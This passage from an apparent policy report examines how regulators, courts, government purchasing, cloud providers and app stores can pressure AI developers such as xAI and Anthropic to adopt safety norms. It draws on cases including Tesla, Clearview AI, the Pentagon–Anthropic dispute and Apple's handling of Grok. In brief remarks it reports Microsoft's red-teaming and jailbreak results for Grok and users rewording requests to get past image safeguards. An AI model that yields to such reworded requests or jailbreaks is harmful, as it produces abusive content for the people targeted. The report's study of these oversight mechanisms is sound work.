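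The five replies did not prove that those carmakers had fixed anything, however. Tesla did not reply, but in May 2021 it began using a camera inside some of its cars to check whether drivers were watching the road. It still let them use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. General Motors had shown in 2017 that a carmaker could prevent this, by selling a system that worked only on highways it had mapped.

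Tesla argued that Autopilot only assists drivers, who must always be ready to take over. In January 2017 NHTSA closed its own inquiry into the Florida crash without finding a defect. So when the NTSB asked for changes eight months later, Tesla could point out that NHTSA, the agency with legal power over it, had not demanded any.

The NTSB therefore turned to its fellow agency, recommending that NHTSA evaluate whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse created an unreasonable risk (quoted in NHTSA 2020). In August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles, NHTSA opened an investigation. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It disputed the agency's analysis but agreed to add warnings and to suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

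Even this fell short of what the board had asked for, because drivers could still switch Autopilot on in places it was not designed for. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a part. It immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall worked, because cars with the new software were still crashing and drivers could reverse part of the remedy themselves.

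Courts and a state agency then added to the pressure. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in 2019 and ordered it to pay about $243 million. That December California's motor vehicle department found Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" misleading and gave the company 60 days to correct it or have its licence to sell cars in the state suspended for a month. The state had been pursuing the case since 2022, but Tesla complied by February 2026, within about two months of the threat to its sales in one of its largest markets.

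CAISI is in much the same position as the NTSB. It can examine a model and recommend changes, but it cannot keep the model off the market. The Tesla case suggests that CAISI's findings will matter most if an agency with enforcement powers is ready to use them. Musk also runs xAI, and the case shows how he has responded to a request from an agency that could not enforce it. It is weaker evidence of how xAI will treat a particular test, since some safety practices may burden a company much more than others.

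### Clearview AI

Clearview's case involved a norm of restraint. For years the largest technology companies could have let users photograph a stranger and find the person's name online, but they chose not to. In 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said Google had built face search and then held it back. None of these companies had made a formal promise, and nothing stopped a newcomer from offering face search.

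Clearview collected more than three billion photographs from websites and social networks and sold access to a search engine for faces. In January 2020 the New York Times revealed that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used it within a year. Twitter, Google, Facebook and other platforms demanded that Clearview stop taking their users' photographs. Clearview answered that the pictures were public and that the First Amendment protected its right to collect them.

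The platforms' demands were weaker than they looked. A few months earlier, a federal appeals court had ruled against LinkedIn, holding that copying public web pages probably did not break the main law against computer hacking. None of the platforms is known to have taken Clearview to court. The company already had the photographs, and its police customers cared more about identifying suspects than about websites' terms of use. News coverage that embarrassed Clearview also made other police departments aware of its product, so in the terms used earlier, some of its customers had a negative L.

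Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act had much more effect. It requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face. It also lets people sue without waiting for a prosecutor or regulator, and sets damages of $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. If Clearview had carelessly scanned the faces of one million Illinois residents, at one violation each, it would have owed them $1 billion, several times what the company was worth.

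The threat worked quickly. By May 2020, less than four months after the Times article, Clearview told a court that it was dropping its private customers and all customers in Illinois. The American Civil Liberties Union sued later that month. Although the suit relied on one state's law, Clearview settled two years later by accepting a permanent, nationwide ban on selling its face database to most private businesses and individuals. It also agreed not to serve any state or local agency in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

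But the settlement still let police elsewhere and the federal government buy Clearview's service, and they continued to do so. In September 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement committed about $3.75 million to it. In February 2026 Wired reported that Customs and Border Protection had agreed to pay $225,000 for a year's access. By then Clearview was advertising a database of more than 60 billion images.

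In a separate group of lawsuits, Clearview could not afford to pay everyone whose face it had scanned, so in March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave them a 23% stake in the company, valued at nearly $52 million. The attorneys general of 22 states objected that the settlement did nothing to stop the practice. It also means that the people who complained about Clearview's business will get more money if the company grows. This may have been the best compensation available from a company with little cash, but a lawsuit meant to change conduct should seek limits on the conduct itself, as the ACLU's did.

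### Comparing the four cases

| Company | Pressure without legal force, and its effect | What changed its conduct | Time from early warning | Disaster or law first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Electric | INPO's inspections and letters produced new programmes under the same managers | NRC shutdown, followed by INPO's letter to the board | 27 months to shutdown, 40 to new leadership | Law; no accident at Peach Bottom, though Three Mile Island had alarmed the industry |
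| OceanGate | Specialists' letter led to more accurate marketing | Nothing until Titan imploded | Five years | Disaster |
| Tesla | NTSB's requests got no official reply; Tesla later added camera monitoring | NHTSA investigation and recall, which only partly met the requests | Six years | Fatal crashes, before NHTSA used powers it already had |
| Clearview AI | Platforms' demands had little visible effect | Lawsuits under the Illinois privacy act | Four months to dropping private customers, 28 to the ban | Law, passed twelve years before the scandal |

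Outsiders got what they wanted soonest in the two cases where the law already existed, once somebody used it. In Illinois, the people affected could start a case themselves. At Peach Bottom, officials acted within a week of hearing from witnesses, although they had spent the previous two years trying milder measures. For AI, it is therefore worth working out before an emergency which official could halt a dangerous release, under what law, and with what evidence.

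The table can't show how often peer pressure or a public letter succeeds. People remember these cases because they ended badly or went to court. If INPO criticised another plant in 1986 and its managers fixed the problem within a month, there was no shutdown to report and probably no book about it. The five carmakers that answered the NTSB are similarly forgotten. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that by about 2010 only 10% to 15% of INPO's grades were a 3 or 4, and that no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. These grades could mean that quiet pressure worked at many plants or that inspectors became more lenient.

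To estimate a success rate, a researcher would need a list of every serious safety request made to every company in an industry over some period, including those granted at once. INPO may have such records for nuclear power, but it keeps its assessments confidential. Someone could still start a list for frontier AI now, recording what each developer was asked to do, when and by whom, and what it had done a year later.

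## Government purchasing

A government can refuse to buy a model that hasn't passed a safety test even if no law requires the test. This needs no new powers, because agencies already choose what they buy and on what terms. But agencies buy AI to get work done, and they may care far more about price, speed or freedom of use than about how the developer tests its models.

### Five tools, from weakest to strongest

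The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many federal agencies share, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets rules for all agencies.

| Tool | Who controls it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scored criterion: safer bidders get extra points | Officials who write the invitation to bid | Documents from bidders that evaluators can compare |
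| Condition for bidding: a developer without, say, an outside test report cannot compete | The same officials, or OMB for all agencies | Proof that each bidder meets the condition, and a reason why the agency needs it |
| Contract clause with audit rights | The contracting officer, or GSA for shared contracts | Test results, logs and incident reports that the developer must hand over |
| Suspending use of the product | The agency using it, or GSA on its shared platform | New information about a risk that the agency cannot reduce |
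| Exclusion from contracts | A debarment official or, for supply chain risks, the head of the department | For debarment, proof that misconduct is more likely than not; for a supply chain risk, a written finding that no milder step would do |

If an agency scores bidders on whether they follow the safety norms, the score changes the outcome only when bids are close, which is why the purchasing preference that localities promised Smith & Wesson did the company little good. Making the norms a condition for bidding is much stronger because a developer that refuses can't win the contract, but the agency needs enough willing bidders to have a real choice. An audit clause lets the agency check what the developer does after signing, when the developer may already be training its next model.

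Debarment is poorly suited to a developer that rejects voluntary safety norms. It exists to protect the government from contractors that cheat or fail to perform, and a developer that openly declines a voluntary test has done neither. Debarring a developer that lied to a buyer about its test results would be much easier.

### Grok and the budget office's rules

In September 2025 GSA made Grok available to every federal agency for $0.42 per agency. According to GSA, the agreement runs for 18 months, until March 2027, and xAI provides engineers to help agencies use the model.

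A coalition of about thirty advocacy groups had already asked OMB to block federal use of Grok. Its August letter, Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok*, cited Grok's antisemitic outputs and the lack of any published federal evaluation. The coalition wrote again in October, and a third time in February 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of women and children. Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026) asked OMB to suspend Grok, investigate how it was approved and require xAI to disclose its safety tests.

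The letters relied on the administration's own rules, to which OMB had added another in December 2025:

- Memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) covers how agencies use AI. For "high-impact" uses, which significantly affect people's rights or safety, an agency must test the system, assess its risks and keep monitoring it. It must stop if it can't reduce the risks enough.
- Memorandum M-25-22, issued with it, carries those requirements into purchasing.
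- Executive Order 14319 (July 2025), "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.
- Memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025) tells agencies to write those two "unbiased AI" principles into contracts and to collect documents from developers, such as a model card and a list of forbidden uses.

The duty to stop using an AI system under M-25-21 applies only to high-impact uses, and each agency decides which of its uses qualify. The coalition read the memorandum more broadly, as requiring agencies to drop any system with severe risks that they can't reduce. Using Grok to summarise a report is probably not a high-impact use, whatever Grok produces for users on X. Agencies can also waive some of the memorandum's requirements.

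In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, Branch, who works for Public Citizen, makes the best argument against this narrow reading. Branch says that agencies must reassess a system when new evidence undermines their earlier view of its risks, and that a model is not under control if people can easily get it to make such images. Agencies would suspend the system temporarily, as a precaution, while they checked. That is sensible policy, but the coalition had little way to enforce it, because OMB both wrote the memoranda and had to decide whether to act on the complaint.

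Timing also helped xAI. M-25-22 applied to purchases that agencies opened to bids from about the start of October 2025, just after GSA announced the Grok agreement. The December memorandum applied mainly to new contracts and renewals. Even full compliance would have left a large gap, because a model can be truthful and politically neutral and still help someone make a nerve agent.

The government has since expanded its use of Grok. By September 2026, the Pentagon had added it to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) reported that Musk shared a post that month saying Grok was helping to power America.gov, a new government website.

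Around the start of October 2026, GSA also issued a new clause for AI contracts as a deviation, a change to contract terms that skips the full process of amending the purchasing regulations. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found that people who had commented on the drafts were partly relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to the revised draft over its "unbiased AI principles" and its possible exclusion of open-source models, among other things (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Those two objections concern political neutrality and the range of products on offer, not dangerous capabilities.

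GSA's next good opportunity to press xAI on safety testing is March 2027, when the Grok agreement expires. The first round of nearly free AI deals is ending. OpenAI's new agreement with GSA, which lasts through 2028, charges agencies for what they use (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). GSA has also started charging agencies for USAi, its shared AI platform, and intends to handle the testing for them (FedScoop, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). If xAI wants a paid agreement, GSA could ask for an outside test of dangerous capabilities before signing, and xAI could lose some revenue by refusing.

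### The Pentagon and Anthropic

GSA can act quickly when the president wants it to. On 27 February 2026, the day Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, GSA announced that it was removing all of them from USAi. In this case the government was punishing a developer for keeping safety limits.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that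 existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and end its business with the government, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. xAI had already agreed to do classified work on the Pentagon's terms.

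Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) covers both rulings, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's opinion at length.

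| | District court, San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes, for publicly criticising the government | No, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
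| Result | Struck down this designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1 |

The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. The exclusion is narrower than Hegseth first announced. In the spring, JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained that it barred Claude from Pentagon work on covered systems but let contractors deal with Anthropic otherwise. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In late November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed three major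 rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

The Pentagon has a serious argument that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military operates. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, says that a supplier can criticise the government or decline its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations. Unlike Anthropic's executives, elected officials answer to voters for a war. This is a strong reason to let the Pentagon buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed and had repeatedly offered to help with.

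The case for designating Anthropic a security risk has weaknesses. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the justification for it emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. By April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

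The appeals court's majority answered that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic's training shapes how each one behaves. The same is true of every developer. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered only deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and receiving a designation.

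The dispute shows that government purchasing can work for or against safety norms, depending on what the buyer wants. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits, much as the police forces that kept buying from Clearview AI wanted to identify suspects. Other officials could use the same tools to demand more safety. If the majority's reading survives, a future defense secretary might treat an outside safety test as an essential contract term and exclude a developer that refused it, but would still have to show a risk to the department's systems. The San Francisco ruling suggests that officials could avoid legal trouble by giving their reasons in writing before acting, considering milder measures, and not attacking the company's opinions on social media.

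The buyer also needs a substitute. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, but by his own department's account the Pentagon had relied on a single model for its classified work. On 10 September, more than six months after the ban, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of that work had moved to other developers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael called the earlier dependence a mistake. An agency that plans to insist on safety tests should have a second developer's model running before it does.

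### California's certifications

State governments also buy AI, and their aims can differ from the federal government's. California's Executive Order N-5-26, issued on 30 March 2026, ordered certifications by 28 July for companies that sell AI to the state. It addresses unlawful content, harmful bias and civil rights.

The first of these covers the kind of images that Grok produced, but none of them covers catastrophic risk. A developer could truthfully certify that it blocks illegal images, checks for discrimination and respects civil rights without having tested whether its model helps people make biological weapons. To cover that risk, the state would have to add it to the form, for example by asking each frontier developer for the results of an outside test and the name of the person who can stop a release.

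How the state treats a company that won't sign also matters. If the state refuses the company's bid, the certification is a condition for bidding. If officials only take the missing signature into account, the certification is closer to a scored criterion, and a low price could outweigh its absence.

### What a contract is worth to a developer

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Anthropic's contract ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year on average. In February 2026, the month of the ultimatum, Anthropic announced that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. The contract was therefore at most about 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue, but it would be up to 10% for a developer with revenue of $1 billion a year.

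The Grok agreement with GSA brings xAI almost no direct revenue. If 500 agencies signed up at $0.42 each, xAI would receive $210. Without the agreement, xAI would lose some prestige and perhaps future sales, but in the short run it would save the time of the engineers it had promised.

The inequality introduced earlier shows what a Pentagon contract can and can't achieve. In its worked example, the test that developers A and B refused cost $40 million a year, and the government's business was worth $100 million a year, half of it replaceable. That $100 million equals the contract's yearly ceiling.

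Developer A already expects to lose $30 million because its customers and employees dislike the refusal. The government can change A's decision by adding more than $10 million to that expected loss, which requires a chance of cancelling the contract above one in five (0.2 × 0.5 × $100 million = $10 million). Developer B's customers like the refusal, so the government would have to threaten B with a loss of more than $59 million. B would still refuse even if cancellation were certain, because it would lose only $50 million.

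A contract of this size could therefore persuade a wavering developer to accept a test, but it is very unlikely to persuade one to hold back a model. A developer with revenue of $14 billion a year takes in almost $1.2 billion a month. If a month's delay reduced that by only a tenth, the developer would lose more than the Pentagon could pay it in a year.

Exclusion from government purchasing puts more pressure on a developer than the loss of a contract alone, because it also affects the developer's other customers. Anthropic told the court that, if all the measures stood, its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be twenty times the yearly value of its contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic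 was trying to show harm when it gave the revenue estimate, but the government offered no evidence against it.

Anthropic refused anyway. It may have expected the courts to step in, which would lower p, the chance of the loss happening. Or C, what the company would lose by giving way, may have been very high, since it said that dropping the two limits would erode its founding purpose. A holdout whose leader sees safety rules as censorship might be just as stubborn about refusing to adopt them. A buyer that threatens such a company should be ready to carry out the threat and work without its product.

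### Signs that a purchasing rule is failing

A purchasing rule can look strict on paper and still leave every developer free to carry on as before. An outsider can check for several warning signs:

- The developer certifies itself, and nobody has the right to check. Ask for the test report, the tester's name and the clause that lets the agency repeat the test.
- Officials grant waivers without publishing them. Ask how many there are, who signed them and when they expire. A waiver with no end date has replaced the rule.
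- The rule covers only new contracts. List the existing ones with their renewal dates, since the agency may have no convenient chance to add a condition until then.
- The terms are secret. The Intercept had to sue to get more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's AI contracts, many of them heavily redacted, so outsiders still can't see everything the developers promised.
- The agency has never turned anyone down. This could mean that every bidder complied, so compare what developers did before and after the rule took effect. If none of them added a test or changed a release, the rule probably only described what they were doing already.

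## Cloud companies and app stores

A developer that can do without government contracts still needs powerful computers and a way to reach its customers. The companies that supply these could refuse to serve it at three points.

| Point of control | What the gatekeeper supplies | What a refusal would stop | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Thousands of chips, rented for weeks or months | Work on the next model | The developer's own data centre, or another cloud company |
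| Hosting | A place in the catalogue from which businesses buy AI models | Some sales to businesses | Other clouds, or direct sales |
| Distribution | A place in an app store | New phone users and app updates | The developer's website |

Only a refusal at the first point could prevent a dangerous model from existing. The other two cost its developer sales.

### What the contracts let a provider do

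Cloud customers agree to an acceptable use policy, the part of a service contract that lists forbidden uses and lets the provider suspend a customer. In its general policy, which dates from July 2021, Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2021) forbids customers to break the law, encourage violence or terrorism, exploit children or attack computer systems. AWS (2025) also forbids using its AI services for deliberate disinformation, sexual images of people who have not consented, or weapons that kill without human control. Google (2025) likewise listed forbidden uses in its October 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

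None of these documents requires a developer to have a safety framework or to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Amazon's come closest, in two places. A customer that uses its AI services for decisions about matters such as medical care or hiring must evaluate the risks of that use, but not of everything else the model could do. Amazon may also consider a customer's "policies and processes" for preventing forbidden content when it judges whether the customer has broken the general policy. A developer's carelessness could then count against it, but only once somebody suspects a forbidden use.

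The published terms for Grok on Microsoft's cloud protect xAI more than they constrain it. Customers must follow xAI's acceptable use policy, and Microsoft gives xAI the right to enforce it against them. Microsoft's contract with xAI may contain safety conditions, but it is private.

So a developer can train a model that would help someone make a nerve agent, and never test it for that, without breaking any of these rules. Someone who used the model to plan an attack would break them, but suspending their account afterwards might be too late.

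Providers have strong powers once they find a breach. AWS (2026) can give a customer two business days to take down forbidden content before removing it or suspending the service, and can skip the notice if the content is illegal. Amazon's customer agreement, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, also permits suspension "immediately upon notice" for a serious breach. When Google suspends a project, it shuts down whatever is running, according to its *Project suspension guidelines*. That would be very expensive for a developer in the middle of training a model.

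### Microsoft's handling of Grok 4

Microsoft has gone further than its published terms require. In the first half of 2025, its chief executive rushed DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 3 onto its cloud. But when Grok 4 came out on 9 July, days after the Grok chatbot had praised Hitler on X, Microsoft spent the rest of the month red-teaming the new model. The Verge reported that one source called some of the early results "very ugly", as relayed in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025). Microsoft then planned a private preview for a few customers.

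Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available to its customers on 29 September (*Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, 2025). During the delay of almost twelve weeks, xAI sold the model directly and published its first model card. Microsoft refers its customers to the card and may have asked xAI for it, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Microsoft wrote that it and xAI had "worked closely to enhance responsible design", but did not say whether xAI had changed the model itself. The measures it did describe are wrapping, which controls what goes into and comes out of a model without altering it. A content filter screens requests and answers, and a safety prompt gives the model standing instructions before it receives the customer's request.

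Microsoft's catalogue entries show how the wrapping grew over the next year. In the table, a jailbreak is a request written to get around a model's safeguards.

| Model | Microsoft's own test findings | Wrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (September 2025) | "Less aligned" than others in the same range, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests | Content filter on by default; customers advised to add safety instructions |
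| Grok 4.1 Fast (February 2026) | May carry more risk than other models | Adds a safety prompt that customers can't turn off |
| Grok 4.3 (2026) | "Less safe" than others, with significantly more successful jailbreaks | Customers must use both the filter and safety instructions |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | None given | None described |

The first three rows come from Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), Moneypenny's *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (2026), and Microsoft's *grok-4.3*, which warns that even the required safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks". Microsoft's entry for the newest model, *grok-4.6*, has no section on safety tests. xAI may have fixed the problem, or Microsoft may have stopped publishing its test results.

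There is also some evidence that the model itself changed. Microsoft's *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026) describes how xAI trained that version to refuse harmful requests, including those for help with weapons. But the entry's warning from Microsoft's testers is about Grok 4.1, so it doesn't show whether the training worked. Microsoft also compares each version of Grok with the other models it sells, so the comparison might not reveal an improvement if competitors improved as much. The safest conclusion is that Microsoft's pressure led to better safeguards around the model, and that its effect on the model itself is unknown.

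Wrapping a model in filters can be useful. Other developers also rely partly on filters to stop people getting help with weapons, and a filter that blocks such a request works even if the model could have answered it. But Microsoft's filter protects only Microsoft's customers. It targets hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, and Microsoft says it may miss other kinds of harm.

Microsoft's pressure has also weakened as xAI has found other hosts. In September 2025, Oracle was the only other outside company selling Grok 4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*. Amazon began selling Grok 4.3 in June 2026 (AWS, *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). By the end of August 2026, Microsoft and Amazon both offered Grok 4.6 on their clouds, and Amazon had also added it to its cloud for American government customers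 (AWS, 2026).

Suppose, with invented figures, that three clouds each bring a developer sales of $100 million a year. If one drops the developer's model and 80% of the lost sales move to the other two, the developer loses $20 million. That is less than the $40 million cost of the outside test in the earlier worked example, so it would still refuse the test. If all three drop the model and direct sales replace only 40% of the $300 million, the developer loses $180 million and should accept the test. But competition law limits how far the three can coordinate. Dropping a model would also have little effect if anyone can download its weights, because customers could run it on ordinary rented servers.

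### Apple and the Grok images

In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did so publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear and did not establish who had consented, so its total is not a count of victims. The New York Times made a more cautious estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. Senator Ossoff's office cites both investigations in its *Letter to X re Nudify Apps* (2026).

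In January, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. They argued that inaction would make "a mockery" of the companies' moderation, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office. They also pointed out that the two companies had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

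Neither company removed the apps, and Apple said nothing in public. But it had been pressing xAI in private, as it told the senators in a letter of 30 January that NBC News obtained and reported in April. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* relays the sequence:

1. Apple found that X and Grok both broke its guidelines, and told their developers to produce a plan for better moderation.
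2. xAI submitted an update. Apple rejected it because the changes "didn't go far enough".
3. The developers submitted new versions of both apps. Apple judged that X had largely fixed its violations but that Grok had not.
4. Apple rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.
5. xAI made further changes, and Apple approved a later version.

During January, xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted the editing of pictures of real people and blocked image generation in some countries. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* calls Apple the instigator of these changes, which probably gives it too much credit, because Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations that month. But Apple's letter shows that xAI changed the app after each rejection,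 which is better evidence of influence than is available for most companies.

Far fewer such images appeared on X afterwards, but NBC News found that users could still produce them by rewording their requests. Apple's rule also applies well beyond Grok, and the Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) pressed the company about other apps used to undress people in photographs.

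Apple succeeded to the extent it did because four conditions held. First, it had a written rule against "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content, which was vague but clearly did not permit undressing strangers. Second, the harm was public, so Apple could prove it without access to xAI's systems. Third, American iPhone users have no other app store, so xAI could not have recovered most of the loss from removal. Fourth, xAI could comply by restricting one feature.

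Apple had its own reasons to act, as did the broadcasters that refused spirits adverts. It defends its control over iPhone apps by arguing that its reviews keep users safe, and the senators said that tolerating Grok would undermine that argument in court. But xAI and X were already suing Apple for allegedly favouring ChatGPT in the App Store, and removing Grok would have given them a new complaint. A private threat let Apple avoid some of that risk and let xAI back down without a public defeat, although other developers could not learn from the case until April.

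Few of these conditions hold for testing a model for catastrophic risks:

| Condition | Grok's images | Catastrophic-risk testing |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Apple bans offensive content | Apple's guidelines require no such test |
| Visible harm | Anyone could see the images | A dangerous ability may stay hidden until someone uses it |
| No substitute | No other store on American iPhones | The same for the app, but people can reach the model through a website or cloud |
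| Cheap fix | Restrict one feature | Publishing a report is cheap; delaying a release is not |

App review also has a technical limit, because Apple examines the app on the phone while the model runs on the developer's servers. xAI can replace the model overnight without submitting a new version of the app, so Apple's approval may be a poor guide to what users get a month later.

Apple and Google could start requiring any app built on a frontier model to link to an outside test report for the current version. Reviewers could check that easily, and most large developers already publish something similar. The rule would probably produce reports more reliably than public criticism has. It would not stop a release unless it also defined unacceptable results, and app reviewers are poorly qualified to decide how much help with virology a model should be allowed to give.

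### Parler's five weeks offline

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, lost its web host and its place in both major app stores within three days in January 2021. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, Google removed Parler's app from its store on the 8th, and Apple did the same on the 9th. Amazon suspended Parler's hosting late on the 10th. Over the previous weeks, Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and it concluded that Parler could not moderate them effectively.

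Parler sued, arguing among other things that Amazon owed it 30 days' notice. On 21 January a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, finding that the contract probably allowed an immediate suspension. Parler returned on 15 February, 35 days after going offline, on servers from SkySilk, a small company in Los Angeles.

The app stores were harder to replace. Apple restored Parler's app in May 2021, after Parler agreed to hide posts in the iPhone app that its software labelled as hateful. Those posts remained available on Parler's website. Google did not restore the app until September 2022.

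Amazon did Parler more harm by taking the whole network offline, but Apple's threat had more effect on how Parler moderated posts. Amazon had no further say once Parler found another host, while Parler had to satisfy Apple to return to iPhones. The moderation change applied only to the iPhone app, which Apple controlled, just as the change to Grok on Microsoft's cloud applied only to the version Microsoft hosted.

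A frontier developer that lost its rented computers in the middle of training would struggle to repeat Parler's recovery. A small web host can run a social network, but only a few companies have tens of thousands of advanced chips to rent, and other developers have usually reserved most of those chips.

### Developers that own their data centres

The developers most often accused of resisting safety norms don't depend much on rented computers. xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, its own computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It built the first part in 122 days in 2024 and then doubled it to about 200,000 chips. SpaceX, xAI's parent, now has enough capacity to rent some out for billions of dollars to customers including Google and Anthropic, according to Lange (2026), in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*.

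*AI Labs Race to Build Enterprise Deployment Layer* reports that Meta expects capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, compared with about $190 billion for Microsoft and about $200 billion for Amazon. Meta is building on nearly the scale of the companies that might refuse to rent to it. It also rents some capacity, including under a contract worth up to $14.2 billion signed in September 2025 with CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. Losing that capacity would slow Meta down, but it could move its most important work to its own data centers.

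A cloud company that refused to rent out its computers would do the most damage to developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent much of what they use, but it has little leverage over xAI or Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI are also the two developers that accepted every promise in the earlier table. A cloud company could still use its leverage to hold them to those promises, or to stop a new developer from growing without making any.

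Suppliers further up the chain might have more influence. Frontier developers need new chips every year or two to keep pace, and most come from Nvidia, whose chief executive signed the September accord. Nvidia can't take back chips it has sold, but it could refuse the next order. A developer that fell a generation behind would struggle to compete, which would hurt it much more than being left out of a cloud catalogue.

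Nvidia has little reason to cut off a customer over safety norms, however. It would give up large sales, and it has invested in xAI. Its best customers would worry about their own supply and buy more from AMD or speed up work on their own chips, which Meta and Google already develop. A dominant supplier that cut off one customer could also expect a lawsuit. The threat is more credible if a government orders the cutoff, but then the pressure is no longer voluntary.

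Power companies are a weaker source of pressure. American utilities generally have to serve similar customers on similar terms, so they can't easily refuse to supply a data centre because its owner skipped a biosecurity test. xAI also generated some of its own electricity in Memphis with gas turbines, which it ran before the county granted a permit for fifteen turbines in July 2025. Opponents could challenge the permit over air pollution, but air-quality officials have no authority to assess Grok's biosecurity risks.

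### How a provider could enforce a safety norm

A cloud company that wanted to require safety practices could borrow most of the procedure from the contracts and cases above:

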